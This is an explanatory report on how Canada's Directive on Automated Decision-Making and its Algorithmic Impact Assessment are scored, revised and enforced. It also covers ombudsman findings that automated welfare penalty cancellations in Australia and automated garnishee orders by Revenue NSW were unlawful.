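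The department must also document what the system does. The older texts referred to the "decisions" of automated systems, and Bitar and colleagues noticed that this might leave out a score that an official then uses to decide. The man's 46 points were that kind of output, so a department could have argued that this clause didn't require it to keep them. The draft added "assessments" to close the gap. It also added a duty to document complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, meaning cases in which an official replaced the system's output with a different decision, and to use those records to find and fix problems. This may be the most useful new clause for an investigator, because it requires the department to gather evidence of its system's problems in one place.

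### After launch

Once a system is in use, the department must monitor its results on a schedule, to catch unintended outcomes and to check that the system still complies with the law and the directive. The draft update added unfair outcomes and human rights obligations to this duty. The published version seems to have kept the human rights obligations, since IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from an advertising trade association published the same week, lists monitoring for human rights implications among the update's key elements.

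The department must also publish information on whether the system meets the programme's objectives effectively and efficiently. A system could do well on this measure without treating everyone properly. For example, a benefits tool could halve processing times while wrongly refusing a small group of applicants.

### What the third review found

Bitar and colleagues wrote their review for consultation and did not speak officially for the government, which may be why it is so frank about the text then in force. They had several complaints:

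- The directive covered services to the public but not decisions about the government's own employees. Meanwhile, news reports had revealed that departments were using automated tools to shortlist candidates for executive jobs.
- It applied to systems that "recommend or make" a decision. Some people took this to exclude systems with a smaller role, although the Secretariat had meant to cover any system that could influence a decision.
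- It required a "meaningful explanation" without saying what one was, so a department could give as much or as little detail as it liked.
- It required peer review but not publication of the results, and did not say when the review should happen.
- It did not say when to publish an impact assessment, and some departments had published theirs only after launch.
- It required tests for bias in the data but not in the model.

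The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) describes how the April 2023 amendments dealt with each of these. The directive now covers hiring, performance management and security screening of employees. Before launching a system, departments must publish the assessment and either the peer review or a summary of it. Bitar and colleagues had recommended criteria for the content of explanations, modelled on French law, which entitles people to know how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used and how it weighted that data in their case. The amendments also added questions to the assessment about why the department wants to automate.

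New systems had until October 2023 to comply, and existing ones until April 2024. An investigator reviewing a refusal from the summer of 2023, for example, therefore needs to check which duties applied on the date of the decision.

### What the fourth review found

The third review dealt mostly with gaps in the directive's text, while the fourth paid more attention to whether departments were following it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives its first goal as to "increase and verify departmental compliance". Five years after the directive took effect, departments still had no duty to confirm to the Secretariat that they had complied. The review proposed that, before launching a system, departments send the Secretariat a summary, approved by the responsible official, of how its use is fair, effective and transparent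 and meets the requirements. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview of what departments had reported.

The other main concern was protecting the people affected, which was why the review proposed the changes on human rights, overrides and recourse. It justified the duty to record complaints and failures mainly as a safeguard for people with disabilities. It also proposed ending the exemption for agents of Parliament. A list of banned uses, such as policing someone solely because software predicted they would commit a crime, was to go into a different directive.

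The draft also removed a protection. The 2023 text required departments to release government-owned source code unless the code processed highly classified data or an exemption in the access to information law would apply. The Secretariat said it dropped this requirement for consistency, because it had already rescinded the rules requiring release of other government code. The change may make the rules more consistent, but it takes away access to code that outside researchers could have used to check a fixed-rule system without asking permission.

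### Who checks, and what follows a breach

The first check on a system comes from the assistant deputy minister responsible for it, who also runs the programme, approves the assessment and signs the summary for the Secretariat. Above that official, the deputy head is accountable for the responsible use of automated systems under the Treasury Board's broader Policy on Service and Digital. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance across government. It also maintains the questionnaire and helps departments fill it in, so it is partly checking work that it advised on.

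The draft describes the Chief Information Officer's role as monitoring implementation and "recommending actions to departments". This resembles an ombudsman's role, but the Treasury Board can use stronger measures. The 2023 text allowed any consequence that the Financial Administration Act permits. According to Bitar and colleagues, these range from training and persuasion in minor cases to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority in severe ones. The fourth review proposed deleting the directive's section on consequences because the Policy on Service and Digital already covered the subject, so if a newer copy lacks that section, it would not mean that the penalties had been removed.

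The Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive by the time of the third review, so the penalties were untested. This is weak evidence of leniency, because departments had published only five assessments by then. The late ones had not clearly broken a rule, since the directive set no deadline for publication.

A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask for an exception. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, the department identifies the requirement, writes a rationale, gets approval from the responsible assistant deputy minister and its own chief information officer, and emails the request to the government's internal Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The guide gives no criteria for granting exceptions and doesn't mention publishing them. If a system appears to lack a required safeguard, an investigator should ask whether the department obtained an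 exception before calling the omission a breach. The written rationale could also show why the department could not comply.

### What a commissioner or a court can do with a breach

A department can breach the directive without breaching the Privacy Act, in which case the Privacy Commissioner may have nothing to investigate. Skipping a peer review, for example, does not misuse anyone's personal information. But some of the duties overlap. The directive requires departments to validate the data they put into a system, and failing to do so is good evidence that a department fell short of the Act's duty on accuracy. The department would struggle to argue that a check was unreasonable when the government's own rules required it.

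The directive's clauses on documentation, stored versions and vendor access also help the Commissioner, because they make it more likely that a department will have evidence to hand over. Treasury Board privacy policy separately requires departments to notify the Commissioner's office of planned systems that may affect Canadians' privacy, so the office can learn about a system before anyone complains. The October 2025 guidance restates this requirement.

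In court, the person would challenge the refusal itself, not the breach of the directive. Canadian judges generally treat government guidelines as relevant to whether a decision was fair or reasonable, but not as law. A clear public commitment to a procedure can also give people a legitimate expectation that officials will follow it. The duty to explain a refusal is probably the easiest to use this way, because administrative law often requires very similar reasons anyway. Bitar and colleagues thought that a department's stated purpose for automating could also help a judge assess whether it had respected someone's procedural rights. A missing peer review would help the applicant much less, because they would still have to show that something was wrong with the decision.

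### Is an internal rule good enough?

There is a decent case for setting these rules by directive rather than statute, because the government can amend a directive without waiting for Parliament. It has done so three times in six years, and the reviews added decisions about employees, tests for model bias and the documentation of overrides. A statute passed in 2019 might still contain the loophole for systems that only "support" a decision.

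Amending the directive is quick by the standards of legislation, but it can take a year or more. The original directive called for a review every six months, yet the first set of amendments took more than 18 months to finalise. Bitar and colleagues recommended a two-year cycle because, they wrote, the small team in charge was almost permanently in "review mode" and had less time to help departments comply. The fourth review began in the summer of 2024 and was open for comments until 8 January 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's government wiki page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The new text followed in June.

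The better argument for the directive is that it applies while the department is still choosing the software and writing the contract. An ombudsman or a court usually gets involved after the system has made mistakes, when the contract is already signed and it is too late to record what officials saw on their screens. The directive also affects companies before they bid, because the government keeps a list of more than 100 prequalified AI vendors that should be able to meet the directive's requirements.

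The objection to the directive is that the executive polices itself at every stage. The Secretariat writes the rules and oversees compliance, an internal board grants exceptions, and the official who wants the system declares that it complies. Even at Level IV, where the potential harm is greatest, the system is approved by a committee of ministers whose government may have promised the programme. The executive can also remove requirements as quickly as it adds them, as the proposal to drop the source code duty showed. Refused applicants, who have the most reason to complain about a breach, cannot enforce the directive.

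The Secretariat's own reviews are evidence against the most cynical version of this objection, because its staff published a long list of the directive's faults and then fixed many of them. But finding faults in a text is easier than telling another department that its system broke the rules. The annual overview proposed in the fourth review would be a better test of whether the Secretariat will do that. If the overview names the departments that fell short, a commissioner will know where to look first, but totals alone would be of little use.

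## How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is scored and used

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire that sets a system's impact level. It gives points for risk and, separately, for the measures the department has taken to reduce that risk. The department answers and scores the questionnaire itself. Because the scoring is public, an investigator can recalculate the result, find the answers that determined it and ask for the evidence behind them.

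### The questions and who answers them

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guidance dated 28 May 2026.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on people with disabilities |
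| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision and service |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Who took part, what concerns they raised |
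| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, recourse, privacy |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** | |

The Secretariat recommends that a team with mixed expertise fill in the form. The team should consult the department's privacy office, lawyers, and diversity and inclusion specialists.

A team that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions, it can understate the risk, because a team that never checked whether its system creates barriers for people with disabilities gets the same score as a team that checked and found none. The guidance also tells departments to be ready to supply documentary evidence for their answers, so an investigator can start by asking for it.

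The points for each answer are public too, which helps anyone who wants to check a score. The Government of Canada's *aia eia js*, which describes the tool's source code, explains that the internal name of each answer ends in its weight, so "item1-3" is worth three points. But project teams can use the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, as many times as they need, so they can also try different answers and see how each one affects the level.

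### From points to a level

The department adds up its risk points to get the raw impact score and divides that by the maximum. The percentage gives the level:

| Impact level | Official description | Share of the maximum | Starts at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0–25% | 0 points |
| II | Moderate impact | 26–50% | 44 points |
| III | High impact | 51–75% | 87 points |
| IV | Very high impact | 76–100% | 129 points |

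The harm a system could do is not enough by itself to put it in Level III, because the 20 questions about impact account for less than a third of the points. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 and no points anywhere else would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. In practice, a system with such serious effects would almost certainly also get points for using personal information.

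The mitigation discount is still in force. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, meaning 62 or more out of 77, takes 15% off its raw score. A department that earns fewer gets no discount.

### How the discount can remove a safeguard

In the Canadian version of the example, the fictional rent supplement tool was at Level II, but its raw score could have been in Level III. Suppose the raw score was 95 out of 169, or 56%. With 62 mitigation points, the department reduces that score by 15%, to just under 81, or 48%, which is Level II. The same reduction can move any raw score from 51% to about 59% from Level III to Level II.

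*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that Level III requires people to take part at specific points in the process and a human to make the final decision. At Level II, the software could refuse the man by itself. The department would also no longer need a contingency plan for when the system is unavailable, which Bitar and colleagues describe as a requirement for the two highest levels.

The discount gives departments a reason to do more than the minimum, and mistakes are easier to find in a well-documented system. But good documentation does not reduce the amount a man loses when his rent supplement is wrongly taken away. Many of the mitigation points also reward measures the directive already requires, such as a process for testing data for bias. The Secretariat says in its guidance that implementing required measures does not change a system's level, which is hard to reconcile with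 giving points for some of them.

The human decision is the hardest safeguard to justify dropping. In an earlier version of the questionnaire, a department earned two points if officials could override the system. Those points could help it reach the discount, after which no official would have to look at the case. A good mitigation score might justify relaxing the rules on approval or training, but an official who reviews a refusal can catch an error before it affects the applicant.

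### An assessment in benefits

The federal AI Register lists an Employment Insurance tool that identifies recalculations that would change nothing. Employment and Social Development Canada published its assessment of the tool in April 2024, according to the Open Government Portal, and named a senior economic analyst as the respondent. According to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives. These recalculations have produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

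The tool is a random forest, a machine learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each old claim, it predicts whether recalculation would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims whose rate is predicted to stay the same and give officers the rest.

The department used an older version of the questionnaire, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The tool scored 30 risk points, or 24%, which put it in Level I. Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. Five questions about effects on rights, equality, health, income and the environment added one point each, because the department answered "little to no impact" to each. The tool earned 29 mitigation points, or 63%, which was too few to reduce its risk score.

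Some of the written answers are poor. The department used the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for critical tasks, in seven different places. In two of them it is supposed to show why the effects on claimants' rights and equality would be small, but it describes benefits to the department. Other answers seem to contradict each other:

- The department answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but also that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions.
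- It answered that the system exchanges data with other IT systems, but also that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other.

A peer reviewer might have asked about these answers, but Level I doesn't require a peer review.

Employment and Social Development Canada had already assessed a closely related model with a shorter version of the questionnaire. The main differences from its earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* are as follows.

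| | Earlier assessment | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes (3 points) | No (0) |
| Role of the system | Replaces a human decision (3) | Supports an officer (2) |
| Connects to other IT systems? | No (0) | Yes (4) |
| Estimated loss to a claimant whose increase the model misses | $300 median, $900 average | No figure |
| Raw score | 27 | 30 |
| Impact level | II | I |

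The level fell even though the score rose, because the newer questionnaire has a higher maximum. If the department had answered "yes" again on public scrutiny, the later score would have been 33, or 26%, which is Level II. The department would then have needed a peer review, a public notice and an analysis of how the tool affects different groups. Scrutiny of the programme may have eased between the two assessments, but the department didn't explain why it changed the answer.

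In both documents, the department says the model is 90% accurate in identifying unchanged claims. In the earlier one, it adds that only about 10% of recalculations change anything. Marking every claim "no change" without reviewing it would therefore also be right about 90% of the time. If the figure means that 90% of the claims the model marks "no change" really are unchanged, the model is no better than that.

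The figure could also mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it would correctly close 810 of the 900 that need no change. The published figure would be the same whether the model wrongly closed five of the other 100 or fifty. Some of those errors would favour the claimant, because recalculation can also reveal an overpayment.

An investigator should be able to find out the model's real error rate, because the department says that agents manually check a random sample of the claims the model predicts will stay the same. She could also confirm that the system keeps an audit trail, a time-stamped record of what it and its users did in each case, and that the department tested its data for bias. Other answers on the form are judgements that no record can settle. The department considers that people claiming unemployment benefits are not "particularly vulnerable"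 and that the stakes are not very high. An investigator may disagree with both, but that wouldn't show that the department filled in the form dishonestly.

### Two assessments in immigration

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that process work permit applications from people already in Canada. Both follow fixed rules written by staff and use no machine learning. They approve the eligibility part of routine applications and sort the others by complexity. Officers then check whether each applicant is admissible to Canada and make every final decision.

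The tools scored 52 out of 126 (41%), which placed them at Level II. Their mitigation score of 35 was two points short of the discount, which would not have changed the level. The department answered that the stakes were very high and that the programme faced intense scrutiny or frequent litigation. But the department expected "little to no impact" on applicants' rights, mainly because the tools cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

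That argument is reasonable for refusals, but it applies less to people whose applications aren't considered routine and so miss the faster route. Officers also receive a spreadsheet that shows how the tool sorted each application. The department relies on training to stop this from influencing them, and checks whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as the tools. An investigator could ask for the results of those checks. The public can't test much, because the department withholds the rules and the spreadsheets to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

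*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares what applicants wrote on Reddit with the department's assessment of its system for sorting visitor visa applications from abroad. This system does use machine learning, in the form of decision trees. It is rated Level II, and the department again expected "little to no impact" on rights. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, so the assessment contains few details about which features of an application the model uses or how the sorting affects waiting times.

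Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration and sorted them into 42 groups by topic. Three groups, with about 5% of the posts, dealt specifically with visitor visas. In those groups, people tried to work out why officers had refused them, compared waiting times and asked how much money they should show in their bank accounts. One woman, who wanted her parents with her when her baby was born, asked whether to reapply for a visa for them. The researchers conclude that the assessment does not capture what waiting and uncertainty mean for applicants.

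The study shows that published assessments don't contain the information applicants ask for, but it is weak evidence about the system itself. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit users are not a representative sample. Applicants also rarely know whether software contributed to a delay, which could have come from a shortage of officers instead.

The same system shows why an investigator should check the date of a peer review. In 2018, the National Research Council, a federal research agency, wrote the review published with Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The directive did not exist yet, and the department acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive requires. At that time, the department was using models only for applications from China and India. It updated both models in January 2022 and added a third for all other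 countries, according to the department's *Question Period Note*. The 2018 review cannot have tested the third model.

### How many assessments exist

At least 20 systems had a published assessment by spring 2026, according to the Open Government Portal and departmental pages. The immigration department runs about half of them. The others include tools for veterans' benefits, border reporting and hiring. One of the newest assessments, the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), covers a virtual assistant for staff who handle public servants' pay.

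Progress was slow at first, with only five assessments at the time of the third review. Bitar and colleagues thought this was because the directive did not apply to systems from before April 2020, the pandemic had taken up departments' resources, and some institutions may not have heard of the directive.

Twenty is very few compared with the 409 systems in the AI Register, but most of those probably don't need an assessment. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use, and many were still in development. The number that do need an assessment is unknown. An internal tool can still help an officer decide a case, and the register leaves out fixed-rule systems.

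The best-known system without an assessment is probably Chinook, which the immigration department has used since 2018 to show officers simplified views of visa applications. Immigration lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, lists seven assessments, none of them for Chinook.

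Neither of the department's arguments would exempt Chinook, because the directive covers simple tools that present client information to officers. Chinook's age might exempt it, unless the department has significantly modified it since April 2020. An investigator should ask for the tool's version history before calling the missing assessment a breach.

All seven listed systems were at Level II, though three used no AI. The department also said nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had received a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. The Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, had done no assessments. It reported buying no AI or automated decision-making services, but that doesn't rule out software it built itself.

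Little research examines the published assessments as a set. *AI Governance on the Ground*, a World Privacy Forum report, draws on interviews with people who run or use the process. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's page on the report, the interviewees included two Treasury Board officials who guided the design of the process and an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand decisions about his clients. His example shows that the assessments have some practical use, but a handful of interviews can't show how accurate the assessments are.

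### Privacy impact assessments and audits

Departments also complete privacy impact assessments, which are easy to confuse with the AIA. They use these to check whether a programme that handles personal information, automated or not, complies with privacy requirements. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Completed Privacy Impact Assessments*, the institution's privacy coordinator and lawyers approve the document, and a copy goes to the Privacy Commissioner's office for review. An AIA has no such reviewer, but the department must publish its detailed results. The public may see only a summary of a privacy assessment, such as Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* on the pilot that sorted visa applications from China.

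A system can have an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) without a privacy impact assessment, or the reverse. The work permit tools had an AIA but no privacy impact assessment. The department did two smaller privacy reviews instead, and lost only one mitigation point.

Das and colleagues describe auditors as testing a system by varying its inputs and examining its decisions for bias, error or harm. For the Employment Insurance tool, an auditor might recalculate several hundred of the closed claims. The AIA only covers whether the department has a process for testing, so a department that answers "yes" gets two points whatever the tests found.

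### Can a self-scored form be trusted?

The department that wants the system also scores its risks, and it can see how many points each answer is worth. The Employment Insurance assessments show how much can depend on one answer. An outsider can't rule out that someone chose that answer to avoid a peer review, though the assessments don't prove it.

Defenders of the AIA can reply that it makes departments think about appeals, bias and record-keeping while they can still change the design. The public can't see whether the questions changed anything, because departments have to publish only the version from just before launch, not the one from the design phase. The earlier Employment Insurance assessment describes a model that "has been used" to sort claims, which suggests that the department finished the form after using the model. An investigator could ask for the design-phase version, if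 there is one, and compare it with the system the department built.

The stronger defence is that a published assessment commits the department to claims that someone can test later. For example, if the spot checks showed that claimants typically lost $1,000, rather than the median of $300 given in the assessment, the department would have to explain why it had expected so little harm.

This works only if the old claims remain available, because departments revise their assessments. The Open Government Portal's record for the visa system, for example, was released in January 2022 and last changed in January 2025.

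Das and colleagues read a version that uses the newer questionnaire, with its 65 risk questions, so the answers from 2022 may no longer be the published ones. An investigator should ask the department for every version, because a changed answer, like the one on public scrutiny, can be found only by comparing versions.

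## Whether the system follows the law

A department can answer every question on an impact assessment honestly and still run an unlawful system, so an ombudsman first asks whether the law allowed the department to make the decision that way, before considering fairness or accuracy. Investigators compare the statute with the business rules in the software, and compare both with what happened to people. Ombudsmen in Australia, New South Wales and Finland have each found a large government system unlawful. In all three cases, fixed rules rather than machine learning produced the unlawful decisions.

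### Three kinds of legal failure

The rent supplement shows how software can break the law in three different ways:

- The department has no authority to automate. The statute gives the decision to an official, and nothing in it lets a computer decide instead.
- The rules in the software are wrong. The statute counts regular income, for example, but the software also counts a one-off back payment. Robodebt's income averaging was a fault of this kind.
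- Nobody exercises a discretion. The statute says that the department "may" refuse people who score below 50, and the software refuses all of them.

The remedy depends on the fault. If the system lacks legal authority, Parliament can provide it. If a rule is wrong, the department can correct it, rerun the old cases and work out what each person should have received. If an official should have exercised discretion but didn't, the fault is harder to correct, because rerunning the case can't show what the official would have decided.

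### From "must" to "may"

Australians on unemployment payments must complete set tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018, people who fail to do so have faced penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia makes the payments and decides on penalties.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the penalties build up. Missing a task without a valid reason earns a demerit. After five demerits, and two checks on whether the tasks were suitable, the person enters the Penalty Zone. They then lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse, two weeks' for the second, and four weeks' for the third, after which they have to apply again. The usual payment in 2025 was about $715 to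 $837 a fortnight, already below an estimated poverty line of $978 for a single adult.

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act said that the department's Secretary "must" impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to do the tasks and had no reasonable excuse. On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether a penalty was the right response to that person's failure. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

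Nobody changed the software, and a Services Australia officer still decided only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that they had none, the system cancelled the payment at once. The officers did not consider the new question either, so the software did not overrule anyone's judgement. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the two agencies made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people, and the Ombudsman found them contrary to law.

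The agencies did have authority to automate, because section 6A of the same Act lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions. It is less certain whether a program can lawfully exercise a discretion, and the Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to get independent legal advice before they try. That question didn't need an answer here, because the software went straight from "no excuse" to "cancel" without exercising any discretion.

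DEWR paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, but the system then automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under section 42AM when it should not have. Section 42AM covers people who fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks. DEWR did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September.

### How two agencies missed the change

DEWR had asked for the amendment and believed that it only gave existing practice a better legal footing. Services Australia was less sure, and in April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was not meant to change any process. Services Australia raised no further concerns, but it could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had satisfied itself.

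DEWR's policy team and lawyers had a similar misunderstanding. The policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said they had never designed the wording to support automation. The Ombudsman found that the consultation had been inadequate, though he acknowledged that officials were preparing a large bill quickly.

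The agencies' best defence is that the explanatory memorandum also said no process changes were expected. But Parliament had enacted the word "may", and the officials' intentions could not change it back to "must".

Quality checks did not catch the problem because they compared the wrong things. DEWR tested whether its code matched its business rules. This is a reasonable way to find coding mistakes, and the system had plenty:

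- Two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long, affecting 1,165 people. DEWR's IT staff had identified one of them in April 2020.
- The fixes for those errors caused another, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.
- A fourth error, present since 2018, put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they could do their tasks.
- A fifth gave people two days too few to reconnect before the system cancelled their payments.

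DEWR's regular checks found the third error, and an analysis of the business rules and the system found the fourth. But if a business rule conflicts with the statute, code that follows the rule correctly will pass the test and still produce unlawful decisions. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but they assumed the automated cancellations were lawful.

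The Ombudsman's guidance says agencies should begin testing with the legislation and test again whenever they modify the system. In this case the law changed but the system did not, so an agency that retested only after modifying the system would not have retested. The guidance also calls for continuous monitoring, which would have been the better safeguard.

### The delay and the missing protections

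Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the first warning. It made no public announcement at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But he concluded that the March draft was enough to act on. By continuing until July, DEWR had left job seekers to bear the risk that its decisions were unlawful.

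The 2022 Act also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal rules for online employment services. The rules had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023 but put it aside after the Robodebt royal commission reported, to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. Parliament had set no deadline, but the Ombudsman found that more than three years was too long, since DEWR could have made the rules and revised them later.

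He thought the missing rules might have reduced the risk of unlawful cancellations, because the draft required quality assurance for automated processes. It is hard to know whether they would have, because DEWR said it already had many of these protections, so it might have treated its existing tests as sufficient.

### The recommendations and the second report

The Ombudsman made seven recommendations:

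1. DEWR should not resume cancellations under section 42AF(2) until it has fixed the errors and can ensure that the process is lawful.
2. The Secretary should make the Digital Protections Framework.
3. Both agencies should give staff a guide, at the start of any legislative drafting, to who must check the effects on automated systems.
4. Staff who make these decisions or work on the policy should have annual training in administrative law, including how to exercise a discretion.
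5. Both agencies should check continuously that the framework complies with the law.
6. They should have a plan for finding errors, measuring their effects and compensating people promptly, possibly in bulk.
7. They should quickly fix automated errors that could harm vulnerable people, and tell the Ombudsman about them in good time.

In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the department's head accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations. She said DEWR had paused all payment reductions and cancellations for failing to complete the tasks until it could show that the process was lawful. The consultancy Deloitte finished a separate review of the computer system in June 2025 and could not vouch for the system's decisions.

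The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined what happened to the 964 people afterwards. About 46% of them were First Nations people, who made up an average of 16% of those using the employment service. Almost a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

By 1 December, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80. They received about $1,445 each on average, close to four weeks of the basic payment. That amount would do little for someone who had also fallen behind on rent and lost their home.

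People could claim more, but they had to find old records to prove their losses, even though the agencies had caused the error. The Ombudsman found this unfair and unreasonable. He recommended that DEWR consider all the harm, including non-financial harm, and help people give evidence before it decided what to pay. When a discretion has not been exercised, there is no correct decision to restore, so DEWR had to review each case and decide what harm the mistake had caused.

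The second report also looked at the decisions that led to the cancellations. Employment service providers, which set most job seekers' tasks and record their failures, often gave Services Australia too little information to judge whether someone could do the tasks. So even if an official had exercised the discretion, the file might not have contained the necessary information. Reviewers overturned a high proportion of the providers' decisions. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspended payments automatically, which made it harder for people to challenge a penalty. The Ombudsman suggested first giving them five days to reconnect or explain themselves.

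DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). The Point (2026) reported that the government had announced $44 million for the framework, largely to pay for human decision-makers, but that welfare advocates criticised the government's response.

### Orders that nobody made

Revenue NSW, the state's tax and debt agency, can recover an unpaid fine by sending a garnishee order to the debtor's bank, which then takes the money from the account. The agency does not need a court's permission and does not warn the debtor beforehand, although the debtor has usually received at least three notices about the fine.

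The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) describes how the agency automated these orders in January 2016. Software selected people using criteria such as how long their fine had been overdue, and removed others, such as anyone known to have died. Every night it sent the banks a file that typically contained thousands of names. No official approved the orders. The agency issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18. It issued over 1.6 million the following year, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*.

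Complaints to the Ombudsman about garnishee orders rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15. Some people found at the checkout that they could not pay for their groceries. In March 2016 the office opened an investigation, which at first was mostly about hardship. Revenue NSW began telling banks to leave a minimum amount in each account. In September 2018 it also added a machine-learning model to exclude vulnerable people from the orders. The model was trained on the records of 60,000 people whom staff had judged eligible for a refund. Complaints fell, and the office closed the investigation in May 2019.

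By then the system was less harsh, but nobody had established that it was legal. The Ombudsman had suggested in December 2018 that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice. The agency decided it didn't need any, because from March 2019 an official would approve each day's orders. The Ombudsman's office still had doubts and asked barristers for an opinion.

The Fines Act says that the head of Revenue NSW can make a garnishee order "only if satisfied" that the law authorises enforcement action. The barristers advised in October 2020 that being satisfied is a state of mind, so an authorised person has to reach it. The Act did not mention computers, but they did not think this alone made the software unlawful. The problem was that in a fully automated system, no person reached that state of mind. The NSW Ombudsman published this advice in *Annexure A* (2021), a case study attached to its November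 2021 report on automated decisions.

The formal findings came in April 2024, after a second investigation:

| Period | How Revenue NSW issued orders for fines | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 – March 2019 | Software issued them without approval | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 – March 2022 | An official approved a list after reading a summary | "Wrong", because the summary gave no clear and complete basis for the decisions and did not record them properly |
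| From March 2022 | An official read a fuller summary and confirmed being satisfied | No adverse finding |

For the middle period, Revenue NSW argued that its officials could have thought properly about each decision even if the form did not show it. The Ombudsman had no direct evidence against this, so he did not find the decisions unlawful. The case only partly supports the view that an agency's main risk is being unable to explain what it did, because the poor records led to the lesser finding but also spared Revenue NSW a finding of illegality.

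The lawyers disagreed about how much discretion the Act leaves officials. Under the Act, enforcement action "is to be taken" once certain conditions are met. The state's Solicitor General, whom Revenue NSW consulted in 2023, read this as an order. The Ombudsman's barristers, though they had real doubts, had come to prefer the view that officials could still decide not to act. They also thought an official had to consider seizing property or placing a charge on land before choosing a garnishee order. The Solicitor General did not think this was required. The more choices the Act gives officials, the more likely an automated process is to skip one.

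The Ombudsman followed the Solicitor General's advice, partly because an agency can reasonably rely on such advice and only a court could settle the matter. But he was wary of the Solicitor General's argument that the large number of decisions made it unlikely that officials had to compare the alternatives in every case. When Parliament passed the Act in 1996, Revenue NSW's predecessor could not have issued nearly as many orders as Revenue NSW does today. If the volume is a result of the software, using it as evidence that Parliament intended a process suited to software is circular.

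Revenue NSW had also used the system to collect other debts, such as ambulance fees, under a different statute. The Ombudsman found this use contrary to law for the year from March 2018, and "wrong" for the following year because of an unacceptable risk that it did not comply with the law. A legal opinion about using software under one Act is a poor guide to whether it can lawfully be used under another.

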